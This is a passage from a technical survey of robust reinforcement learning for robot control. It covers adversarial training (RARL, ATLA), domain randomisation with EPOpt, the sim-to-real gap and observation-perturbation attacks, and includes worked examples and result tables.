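The deviation shrinks over time if $f$ is between −1 and 1 and never settles otherwise. At each step the protagonist's cost is $x^2+(kx)^2-2.0736\,(\ell x)^2$. The last term is the H-infinity charge for the adversary's force, which in a zero-sum game counts as a credit to the protagonist. Starting from $x=1$, the total cost of a stable system is

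$$\frac{1+k^2-2.0736\,\ell^2}{1-f^2}.$$

Suppose training starts at $k=4.6$ with no adversary. Then $f=0.63$, so the system is stable. The adversary now learns while $k$ stays fixed. The total cost is about 37 at $\ell=0$, 51 at $\ell=1$ and 103 at $\ell=2$, and it grows without limit as $\ell$ approaches 2.47, where $f$ reaches 1. The adversary therefore has no best policy, and following its gradient makes the system unstable.

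A run that starts at $k=6.6$ survives this step. The adversary settles at $\ell=-2.56$, where $f$ is about −0.65. RARL then freezes the adversary and trains the protagonist, whose cost falls from 54 at $k=6.6$ to about 5 at $k=4$ and −54 at $k=3$. It falls without limit as $k$ approaches 2.92, where $f$ again reaches 1. The frozen adversary pushes in proportion to the deviation, so a larger deviation makes it use more force, which lowers the protagonist's cost. By the training objective, the protagonist therefore keeps improving until the system becomes unstable.

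Both failures occur even when the algorithm computes every gradient exactly, so more simulated data would not prevent them.

Zhang, Hu and Başar repair the method in two ways. They first require a starting policy that stays stable against the worst adversary, which they call robust stability. This amounts to an H-infinity bound on how much the adversary's force can affect the cost. In the example it reads

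$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{2.0736}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1+k^2}}{1-|2.7-0.45\,k|}<1.$$

The left-hand side is about 1.33 at $k=4.6$, which violates the bound, and about 0.95 at $k=6.6$, which satisfies it. A policy that violates the bound can often be adjusted in small steps until the bound holds.

They also change the schedule so that after each small update to the protagonist, the adversary trains until it has found its best response to the new policy. This keeps the protagonist from exploiting a frozen opponent. In game theory this is a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, arrangement, since one player moves while taking the other's best response into account. If the initial policy is robustly stable and the steps are small enough, every later policy is also robustly stable, and training converges to the solution of the game. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019),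 an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found similar behaviour in a related linear problem, where two of three training methods stayed within an H-infinity bound without an explicit step to enforce it.

In simulations, faster schedules also often worked when the starting policy was robustly stable, but some failed. The proofs cover only linear systems, and checking the starting policy requires computing or estimating its H-infinity gain. There is no simple way to do this for a neural network that controls a walking robot, so most later work on deep networks limits what the adversary can do or gives it a different goal.

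### Disturbing the agent's own actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) lets the adversary interfere only with the agent's actions. It defines two versions, each with a single number $\alpha$ as the perturbation budget. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$ at each step. In the noisy version, the system always carries out the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$, where $a$ is the agent's action and $\bar a$ the adversary's.

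Suppose a car's policy steers straight ahead, the adversary steers fully left, and $\alpha=0.1$. In the probabilistic version, the car steers fully left on about one step in ten, as if something had struck it. In the noisy version, it steers slightly left on every step, as if its wheels were misaligned.

The probabilistic version is a special case of a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, so some deterministic policy is always optimal and the game's value is the same whichever player commits first. Tessler and colleagues prove that a form of alternating training converges to this value if each agent update finds the optimal response. Their proof does not cover the noisy version, which may need a randomised policy. For finite problems, *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives an algorithm for the probabilistic version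 that needs close to the minimum amount of data.

The convergence proof no longer applies with neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic. They tuned it on Hopper, then tested it on other MuJoCo tasks with masses the agent had not encountered in training. On most tasks, both versions earned more reward than the standard algorithm, even without disturbances. On InvertedPendulum, however, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited the pendulum, or that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

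In theory, training the adversary more than the agent should make no difference to the probabilistic version, but it lowered performance in experiments, possibly because the agent then received fewer updates.

A single $\alpha$ is much easier to choose than a full uncertainty set, but it restricts the adversary to what the agent's own actuators can do. For example, a car's steering and brakes cannot reproduce a pedestrian stepping into the road, so training against an adversary that acts through them does little to prepare the agent for that danger.

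### An adversary that prefers small disturbances

In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) measured failures as well as reward. In their simulation, a car has ten seconds to keep its lane or change to another on a straight, empty road. The adversary can alter the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. Leaving the road counts as a collision, carries a 5-point penalty and ends the run.

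In a zero-sum game, the adversary nearly always does best by using its maximum force. Ma and colleagues observed that, as a result, some policies became too cautious, others failed so often early in training that they never recovered, and others adapted to the constant maximum force and performed badly under anything else.

Ma and colleagues address this by giving the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbances below a set limit. While the car still drives badly, a small push does almost as much damage as a large one, so the adversary takes the bonus. As the car improves, small pushes stop working and the adversary has a reason to use larger ones. With this bonus the game is no longer zero-sum, and they call it semi-competitive.

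They trained policies with and without the bonus, using either RARL or neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), in which each player trains against an average of the other's past behaviour instead of its latest policy. They then ran each policy 500 times in each of several tests, including random disturbances, a new adversary, slower steering and a different distance between the axles.

NFSP with the bonus had no collisions under random disturbances or against the new adversary. With the changed steering and axles, it had fewer collisions than ordinary training but earned slightly less reward. Most of the other robust methods did worse than ordinary training on both reward and collisions.

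This is direct evidence that training against an adversary can make a policy less safe, even when the reward penalises the relevant failure. The good result is limited because, with no failures in 500 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, and a road with no other vehicles excludes most of the ways a car can crash.

### Matching the adversary to the agent's progress

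*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) explains why an adversary often improves faster than the policy it trains against. When a system is hard to stabilise, learning to destabilise it is easier than learning to keep it stable. An adversary that is too strong can even leave the final policy less robust. The paper's method adds a dissipation inequality, a condition from control theory that limits how much a system's stored energy can grow under a given disturbance.

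Other methods start with a weak adversary and strengthen it during training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. CAT strengthens the adversary on a schedule that the designer sets by hand. QARL, which Reddi and colleagues developed, instead makes the adversary more rational as training goes on. A fully rational adversary always chooses the most damaging action, while a less rational one often chooses others.

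RACER, the method Wu and colleagues propose, makes two changes to QARL. The first is a measure of risk $R(s)$, which rises when, for example, a walker's torso drops below a set height. The adversary's reward becomes $-(r+R(s))$, so it loses reward whenever the robot is close to falling. This penalty depends on the robot's state and not on the force, so it gives the adversary an incentive to keep the robot out of risky states, although Wu and colleagues describe it as weakening the attack in those states.

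RACER's second change is to penalise large differences between the agent's two value estimates. The underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating values. An adversary widens the gap between their estimates. If one critic estimates 100 and the other 60, the algorithm uses 60, which may be far too low.

In the main experiment, each finished policy stayed fixed while a new adversary trained against it. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five seeds. MixedNE-LD, another RARL variant, adds random noise to the updates to help training escape poor solutions. The SAC scores are not directly comparable because they come from runs without an adversary.

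| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no adversary) | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
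| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on all four tasks, but its lead over the next-best method trained against an adversary is never more than one and a half standard errors across seeds, so chance could explain any one of these leads. Coming first on all four tasks is still some evidence in its favour. The original RARL does about as well as the later methods that preceded RACER, and beats QARL on two of the four tasks.

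Wu and colleagues report further results that support the same conclusion. RACER had the highest average return when they varied properties such as mass and friction without an adversary. Removing either of RACER's two changes lowered its performance, and adding both changes to RARL and MixedNE-LD improved those methods on Cheetah-Run. However, RACER's performance depends on the weight of the critic penalty. In a separate test on Walker-Run, it scored 264 at the weight they chose but 205 at ten times that weight, which is below QARL's 214.

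RACER's measure of risk resembles a safety requirement because it specifies states a designer would want a robot to avoid. But it appears only in the adversary's reward, so the protagonist gets no direct penalty for being in those states. The adversary now tends to keep the robot away from them, so the protagonist may also get less practice at recovering from near-falls.

The designer still has to choose the maximum force by hand. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.005 for Cartpole and 1.0 for the other tasks, lowering it in sensitive environments to keep the protagonist's policy from collapsing. A limit chosen this way reflects how much disturbance the agent can learn from, but the agent may meet larger disturbances in use.

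## Training across many randomised simulators

An adversary's pushes can imitate errors in a simulator, but a designer can also vary the simulator itself. If a robot might weigh either 5 kg or 7 kg, the agent can train at both weights. Domain randomisation does this on a large scale by drawing the simulator's parameters at random for each run. Its basic form has no adversary and maximises the average return rather than the worst-case return.

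### The reality gap

Salvato, Fenu and colleagues (2021), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, define the reality gap as a mismatch between a controller's simulated and real performance, caused by an inaccurate simulation. The outcome they consider worst is a controller that works in simulation and fails its task on the real robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use two terms instead of one. For them the reality gap is the difference between the two environments, and the performance gap is the difference it makes to a policy's expected return:

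$$G(\pi)=\big|J(\pi,P_{\text{sim}})-J(\pi,P_{\text{real}})\big|.$$

The first gap never closes completely. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid and its motors as instantaneous, and few include the drop in battery voltage that weakens a real robot's joints under load. Training can make these errors matter more, because a policy may earn a high return in simulation by exploiting them. The performance gap can still be small if the policy is insensitive to the errors.

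A small performance gap does not make a policy good, though. A robot that stands still and earns no reward in either environment has a gap of zero. In her doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Real World Dynamical Systems*, Salvato (2022) proposes judging a training method by how close its policies come to the best possible return, how much effort the training takes, and how large the gap is.

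The thesis sorts twenty papers on the problem into three groups. Eleven use domain randomisation. Two, including the original RARL paper, train against an adversary, and both report results only from simulation. The other seven use transfer learning, which brings the real robot into training during or after the simulated phase.

This literature discusses danger mainly as a reason to use simulators. Salvato and her coauthors warn in the survey that trial and error on a real robot may have dangerous outcomes, and the thesis also cites the risk of damage to the robot and its surroundings. Training in a simulator makes exploration safe, but deployment can still be dangerous. Aljalbout and colleagues write that a failed transfer can endanger the robot and any people nearby, and *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) also attributes execution risks to the gap between simulator and reality.

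### A new simulator for every run

Domain randomisation first became popular for images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. On real camera images it was accurate to 1.5 cm, enough for a robot to grasp objects in a cluttered scene. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world might be just one more variation for the network.

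The same idea applies to physics. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, used it to train a simulated one-legged hopper, and their experiment is a convenient example of the procedure:

1. Build a simulator and choose which of its parameters are uncertain. For the hopper these were torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia.
2. Choose a distribution for each parameter. Torso mass, for example, had a mean of 6 and ranged from 3 to 9.
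3. Draw one value for each parameter and simulate a run with the current policy, which does not receive the values.
4. Repeat step 3 for many draws, 240 in this case, and update the policy to raise its average return over those runs.
5. Go back to step 3 until training ends, then use the policy without further training.

If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution and $P_\theta$ the simulator with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

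$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[J(\pi,P_\theta)\big].$$

A friction value drawn in step 3 applies throughout the run. Domain randomisation therefore preserves the links between states that a rectangular uncertainty set breaks, and the agent never trains on impossible combinations, such as a floor that is icy on one visit and dry on the next.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes the effect as regularisation, meaning that it stops the agent from overfitting to one simulator. Such overfitting can be severe. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained separate policies for the hopper with its torso mass fixed at 3, 6 or 9, and each policy made the hopper fall when the mass was even slightly different.

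### From the average to the worst fraction

A policy can have a high average return across simulators and still fail in one of them. Suppose there are ten equally likely simulators. Policy A gets a return of 100 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, while policy B gets 80 in all ten. Policy A has the higher average, 90 compared with 80, despite failing in the tenth simulator.

| Simulators included in the average | Policy A | Policy B |
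|---|---|---|
| All ten | 90 | 80 |
| Worst five | 80 | 80 |
| Worst two | 50 | 80 |
| Worst one | 0 | 80 |

Plain domain randomisation prefers A. An objective that averages over fewer than the worst five simulators prefers B.

EPOpt, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, maximises this kind of partial average, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a fraction $\epsilon$, let $y_\epsilon$ be the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction $\epsilon$ of simulators. Then

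$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[J(\pi,P_\theta)\;\big|\;J(\pi,P_\theta)\le y_\epsilon\big].$$

Setting $\epsilon=1$ gives the ordinary average, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero the objective approaches the worst case over the range.

The algorithm needs only a small change to step 4. With $\epsilon=0.1$, it simulates 240 runs, keeps the 24 with the lowest returns, and updates the policy on those alone. Starting with a small $\epsilon$ made learning unstable, probably because an untrained agent also needs to learn from good runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore began with $\epsilon=1$ and lowered it later.

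Each simulator contributes a single run, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a difficult simulator from an unlucky run in an easy one. It therefore trains on the worst tenth of runs, which may not exactly match the worst tenth of simulators. This may be an advantage for safety, since accidents happen in single runs.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the hopper policies on a grid of parameter values. "Single model" refers to a policy trained only at the mean values.

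| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 646 |
| $\epsilon=1$ (average) | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 |
| $\epsilon=0.5$ | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 |
| $\epsilon=0.2$ | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3259 |
| $\epsilon=0.1$ | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 |
| $\epsilon=0.05$ | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 |

Randomisation alone nearly doubled the mean return. Optimising for the worst tenth of returns ($\epsilon = 0.1$) instead of the average then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile improved much less, and lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.05 barely changed it.

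The returns also roughly indicate how often the hopper fell, since Rajeswaran and colleagues equate a return above about 2,500 with hopping forward for a whole run without falling. The policy that maximised the average return missed this threshold in more than a quarter of the tests, and the policy with $\epsilon=0.1$ missed it in 5% to 10%. EPOpt reduces falls here because a fall ends the run and so produces a low return. It would not select a dangerous run that still earned a high return.

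In another test, the training simulators all had a torso mass of 6 and differed only in the other three parameters. The policy still handled a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied in training. Randomising some parameters can therefore partly protect against errors in others, at least when both affect the motion in similar ways.

### What the average means for one robot

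If a policy does well on average over the training range, how badly can it do on a particular robot with parameters in that range?

A policy's loss in a simulator is the best return any policy could achieve there minus its own return. Losses are never negative, so with $N$ equally likely simulators the loss in any one of them is at most $N$ times the average loss. If the best possible return in each of the ten simulators above is 100, policy A has an average loss of 10, and the bound on its loss in any one simulator is 100, which is its actual loss in the tenth.

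The bound weakens as the designer adds simulators. With 1,000 simulators, a policy can average 99.9 and still return 0 in one. CVaR has the same limitation on a smaller scale. If there are 100 simulators and the worst ten average 80, one of those ten could return 0 while the other nine return about 89.

The average return is a good forecast for a large fleet of robots whose parameters vary as they did in training, but not for a single robot. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the training distribution as the designer's subjective belief about the target, but the robot has only one mass and one set of joints. If these match the simulator in which policy A fails, the robot will fail on every run, even though the policy does well in the other nine simulators.

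### Policies with memory

A policy can do better than this if it identifies which simulator it is in. If nine of the ten simulators have a dry floor and the tenth has an oily one, a policy with memory could take a careful first step, detect any slip, and change its gait. If the careful step reduces the return by 2 on a dry floor and the adjusted gait earns 80 on the oily one, the average is 96.2 and the worst case is 80, which is at least as good as A and B on both measures.

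In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) build their theory on this ability. They model training as a latent MDP, in which each run starts with an MDP chosen at random from a set and the agent is not told which. The best policy generally depends on the history of the run, so designers often use recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

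Chen and colleagues then bound the loss of the best such policy in the real world over a run of $H$ steps. If the set is finite and any two of its simulators differ clearly somewhere, the loss grows no faster than $\log^3 H$. If the simulators aren't separated in this way, or if there are infinitely many and they satisfy a smoothness condition, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$. Ignoring constants, a loss of $\sqrt{H}$ is 100 over 10,000 steps, or 1% of the largest possible loss, and 0.1% over a million steps. The agent makes mistakes while it identifies its surroundings, and these add less to the average loss per step when the run is longer.

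These results depend on three assumptions:

- One of the simulators matches the real world exactly.
- Training finds the best policy for the whole set. Deep reinforcement learning can approach this but offers no proof of having reached it.
- In every simulator, the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time.

The third assumption matters most for safety, because it means that no mistake is permanent. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, which can easily return to an earlier position. They also prove that without this assumption, the loss in some problems grows in proportion to $H$, which makes domain randomisation useless for them. The assumption fails for a robot that cannot get up after a fall. If its first careful step on the oily floor topples it, it cannot use what it learned from that step. The theory is therefore most reassuring for tasks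 in which mistakes are easy to undo.

### Choosing and adapting the range

Wide randomisation ranges are more likely to include the real robot, but they also require one policy to handle more situations. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that the theoretical bound for uniform sampling grows as $N^3\log N$ for $N$ candidate simulators, so going from 10 candidates to 20 raises the bound about tenfold. The actual loss may grow much more slowly, but the bound is a reason not to add implausible simulators as a precaution.

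The remedy studied in that paper is to fit the distribution to recorded data from the real system before training begins. EPOpt includes a version that does so between rounds of training. The robot tries the current policy, and the algorithm gives more weight to parameter values that predict the observed motion well, in proportion to

$$\text{prior probability of }\theta\;\times\;\text{probability of the observed motion under }\theta.$$

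Rajeswaran and colleagues tried this on a hopper whose mass and friction were far from the initial guess. After five runs on the target, they had a policy that returned more than 2,500, and after eleven they had a good one. TRPO trained from scratch would have needed over 20,000 runs. However, the target was another simulator. On a real machine, the early runs would use a policy that had not yet adapted, and some might well end in falls. The method also works poorly if the initial distribution gives the true values very little probability, because it then rarely samples them.

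Designers can also adapt the range to the policy's progress. When the AI company OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, its algorithm started with narrow ranges and added new environments once the policy had succeeded often enough in the existing ones. This keeps training manageable, but the ranges widen based on what the policy can already do in simulation, not on measurements of the real hand. Salvato reports that the policy did worse on the real hand than in simulation.

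### Evidence from real robots

The early experiments that Salvato reviews had mixed results. Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to fly through corridors using only synthetic images, and it flew well in real buildings but crashed when it met reflective glass doors. Peng and colleagues trained an arm to push objects, and it did about as well in reality as in simulation even though the simulator was poorly calibrated. In a third experiment, on folding towels with a robot arm, heavy randomisation sometimes kept the trained behaviour from transferring successfully.

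Tan and colleagues compared randomising the simulator with improving it as ways to get a four-legged robot to trot and gallop outside simulation. They found that improving the simulator was essential because randomisation could not make up for a poor one. Later, Siekmann and colleagues trained a two-legged robot to climb stairs by randomising the terrain. A policy with memory had a higher overall success rate than one without, and also beat a policy with memory that trained in a single environment. This fits the theory of Chen and colleagues.

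Salvato concludes that a robust controller does not necessarily transfer, because the variations in training may not correspond to the simulator's actual errors. She adds that many of the methods were never tested on a real robot. In *Crossing the gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns similarly write that many papers on policies that go straight from simulation to reality lack a thorough real-world evaluation or play down the engineering and task-specific tuning behind their results. Published successes may therefore overstate what randomisation achieves by itself.

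The technology has improved a great deal since the first experiments. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel, four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, and racing drones that have beaten human champions. They still recommend first making the simulator more accurate, then using training methods such as randomisation to handle the remaining errors. The last steps are to test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again. These tests are needed because the simulated return doesn't measure the remaining gap between simulation and reality, but they expose the robot to whatever the simulator models incorrectly.

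In an article for The Robot Report, Agility Robotics credits simulation with teaching its humanoid robot Digit to recover its step in situations where the physics is hard to model. When Digit does lose its footing, the cause is often something the company has no good model for, such as an object caught on the robot or a foot that slips unexpectedly.

Safety equipment can widen the gap between the simulator and the real robot. Engineers often add protective mechanisms, such as virtual walls that keep robots out of certain areas, to the real robot but not to the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues note that these mechanisms change how the robot behaves, and that a policy may not respond properly to one that was absent from training. If a designer adds a virtual wall only after training, they can no longer rely on the return measured without it. For the policy to learn to work within the wall,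 the designer has to include it in the simulator.

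## Training against errors in what the agent observes

Randomising mass and friction prepares a policy for unfamiliar physical conditions, but the policy still trains on exact readings of the robot's position and speed. A real robot relies on sensors, and their errors can lead the policy to choose an action suited to a situation the robot is not in. Neural networks make this problem worse, because changes to an image that a person would not notice can completely change a network's output. Most research on state uncertainty therefore trains policies against an adversary that alters the agent's observations but not the environment.

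### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined this setting as the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). It adds one element to an ordinary MDP, a set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may report when the true state is $s$. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The adversary observes the true state $s$ and reports some state $\tilde s$ from $B(s)$.
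2. The policy chooses an action $a$ from $\tilde s$.
3. The reward and the next state follow from $a$ and the true state $s$.

The set $B(s)$, called the perturbation budget, usually contains every reading in which each number is within some radius $\epsilon$ of its true value. If the true gap to the next car is 8 metres and $\epsilon$ is 3 metres, the adversary can report any gap from 5 to 11 metres.

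As with a rectangular uncertainty set, fixing the policy turns the adversary's task into an ordinary MDP. Here the adversary's "action" in state $s$ is the report $\tilde s$, and the chance of each next state is

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\tilde s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy under mild conditions, so every fixed policy without memory has a worst adversary. Its worst-case value, written $\underline V^\pi$, satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum over reports:

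$$\underline V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\underline V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

Repeated backups converge to this value for the same reason as in robust value iteration.

Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can choose the best action for each state separately, and the resulting policy is optimal from every starting state. In an SA-MDP, the agent chooses an action for each report, and the same report can come from several true states that need different actions.

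For example, suppose a barrier blocks either the left or the right lane, and the adversary can report either side wherever the barrier is. A car earns 1 for taking the open lane and 0 for taking the blocked one, and the run then ends. Always going right earns 1 if the barrier is on the left, whatever the adversary reports, and always going left earns 1 if it is on the right. But no single policy can guarantee 1 in both cases. If the adversary always reports "left", a policy that responds by going right with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average when the barrier is on the left and $1-p$ when it is on the right.

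The best policy therefore depends on how often each case occurs. If the barrier is on the left in 70% of runs, always going right earns 0.7 on average, and no policy can guarantee more.

Zhang and colleagues proved that some SA-MDPs have no memoryless policy that is best from every state, and left open whether memory could help. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory does not help in general. The paper also proves that a best policy with memory exists in finite problems with a known starting distribution. With several agents, the usual kinds of solution can fail to exist.

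### Two sources of weakness

A false observation can cause harm because the policy network reacts sharply to a small change in its input, or because the policy takes a route that requires more accurate information than the agent has.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) isolate the second problem in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, using an agent that has no neural network. The agent moves across a grid towards a target and looks up its action for each square in a table. Its policy is optimal when the reported position is correct, but when an adversary can shift that position by one square, the agent repeatedly walks into the same trap.

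A policy with memory almost eliminated the damage, earning close to the maximum reward with only eight internal states to keep track of the past. But the solver computed this policy for one fixed adversary, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would do against an adversary that adapted to it.

### Smoothing the policy

The most direct remedy for a network that overreacts is to train it to choose nearly the same action for all nearby observations. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that this limits the damage. Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities for a true state and for any allowed report of it. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a simple version of such a bound is

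$$V^{\pi}(s)-\underline V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At each step the adversary can shift at most $d$ of the probability to worse actions. No two actions differ in value by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so each shift lowers the expected return by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. Summing over the discounted steps multiplies this by another $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total loss is at most $d/(1-\gamma)^2$.

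This bound is too loose to guarantee much in practice. At $\gamma=0.99$ the highest possible value is 100, and a $d$ of just 1% permits a loss that large. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require the probabilities to differ by no more than 0.01%.

The bound still suggests a training method. SA-PPO starts from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training policy networks, and adds the penalty

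$$\kappa\,\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(s),\pi(\tilde s)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The training algorithm can estimate the maximum by searching for a bad $\tilde s$ with gradient steps, which may miss the worst one. It can also compute an upper bound on the network's response, which may exaggerate the difference.

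SA-DQN applies the idea to deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Its penalty discourages the network from ranking a different action first for a nearby observation. RADIAL, a later method by Oikarinen and colleagues, also uses bounds on the network's outputs but builds them into an adversarial loss function.

Smoothing can lower a policy's return when there is no attack, because some small differences in observation call for different actions. A policy that ignored its observations would be perfectly smooth but useless for most tasks. On HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, SA-PPO's return without an attack was 3,632, about half of ordinary PPO's 7,117. On Hopper, the strongest penalty that Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried reduced the return without an attack to 1,436, from 3,705 at the usual setting.

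Smoothing also does not change which route the policy chooses. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) illustrates this with an agent that can walk home either close to a bomb or well away from it. Even a very smooth policy may be vulnerable on the route close to the bomb, where a slight change of direction is enough to reach it.

### Alternating with a learned attacker

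The worst adversary for a fixed policy is the solution to an MDP, so reinforcement learning can approximate it. Zhang and colleagues (2021) train a second network that receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation, which the algorithm clips to the budget. This network learns by trial and error, without access to the policy's internal workings.

The resulting attack was much stronger than earlier ones. The table shows the average return of ordinary PPO policies in four simulated tasks. Ant is a four-legged robot, and Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack from the 2020 paper.

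| Task | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 3007 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 489 | −660 |

The Robust Sarsa attack mostly stopped Ant and HalfCheetah from making progress, while the learned attack made them run backwards. Random noise of the same maximum size did far less damage. Under it, Ant lost only about 7% of its return, and ordinary PPO got higher returns than SA-PPO on both tasks. Training for the worst case can therefore be a worse choice than ordinary training when the designer expects only random sensor noise.

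Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) uses this attacker during training. As in RARL, the agent and the adversary take turns learning. The agent's problem is harder than in RARL, where the agent observes the true state and so faces an ordinary MDP when the adversary is fixed. In ATLA, the agent faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the current observation does not identify the state and earlier observations may help. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried policies based on a recurrent long short-term memory (LSTM) network.

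They trained 21 agents with each method, attacked every agent in six ways, and reported results for the agent with median robustness. In the table, the first number is that agent's return without an attack, and the second is its lowest average return under any of the six attacks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 5687 / −872 | 7117 / −660 |
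| PPO with memory | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5696 / −513 | 5609 / −886 |
| SA-PPO | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 4292 / 2511 | 3632 / 3028 |
| ATLA | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 4894 / 33 | 5417 / 2170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5612 / 716 | 5766 / 2485 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothing | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 5359 / 3765 | 6157 / 4806 |

Memory by itself made little difference, but it improved ATLA on every task. Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than SA-PPO on all four tasks, although the paper's text claims it did better on Hopper and Walker2d. Combining alternation, memory and smoothing worked best on every task, which supports the view that weaknesses in the network and in the policy need separate remedies. Smoothing mattered most on Ant, where the adversary can alter 111 observed numbers, compared with 11 on Hopper.

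The scores for policies with memory may overstate their robustness. The proof that the strongest adversary solves an MDP with the same states assumes that the policy has no memory. If the policy remembers past observations, the strongest attack may depend on them too, and an attacker without memory could miss it.

Sun and colleagues later developed PA-AD, a stronger attacker that uses knowledge of the policy's internal workings. They called alternating training with this attacker PA-ATLA. Liang and colleagues criticise both alternating methods for roughly doubling the data and computation needed for training. They also found that a Walker agent trained with PA-ATLA learned to hop on one leg. The agent earned a high return under attack, but they suspect it had adapted too closely to one attacker.

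### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Worst-case-aware Robust RL (WocaR-RL), a method by Liang and colleagues, works out which actions an attacker could make the agent take. It then trains a second critic to estimate the return if the attacker always caused the worst of those actions, without having to train an attacker.

Let $\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi)$ be the set of actions that the policy would choose for some observation within radius $\epsilon$ of $s$. The worst-attack Bellman operator updates an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

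$$(\underline T^{\pi}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

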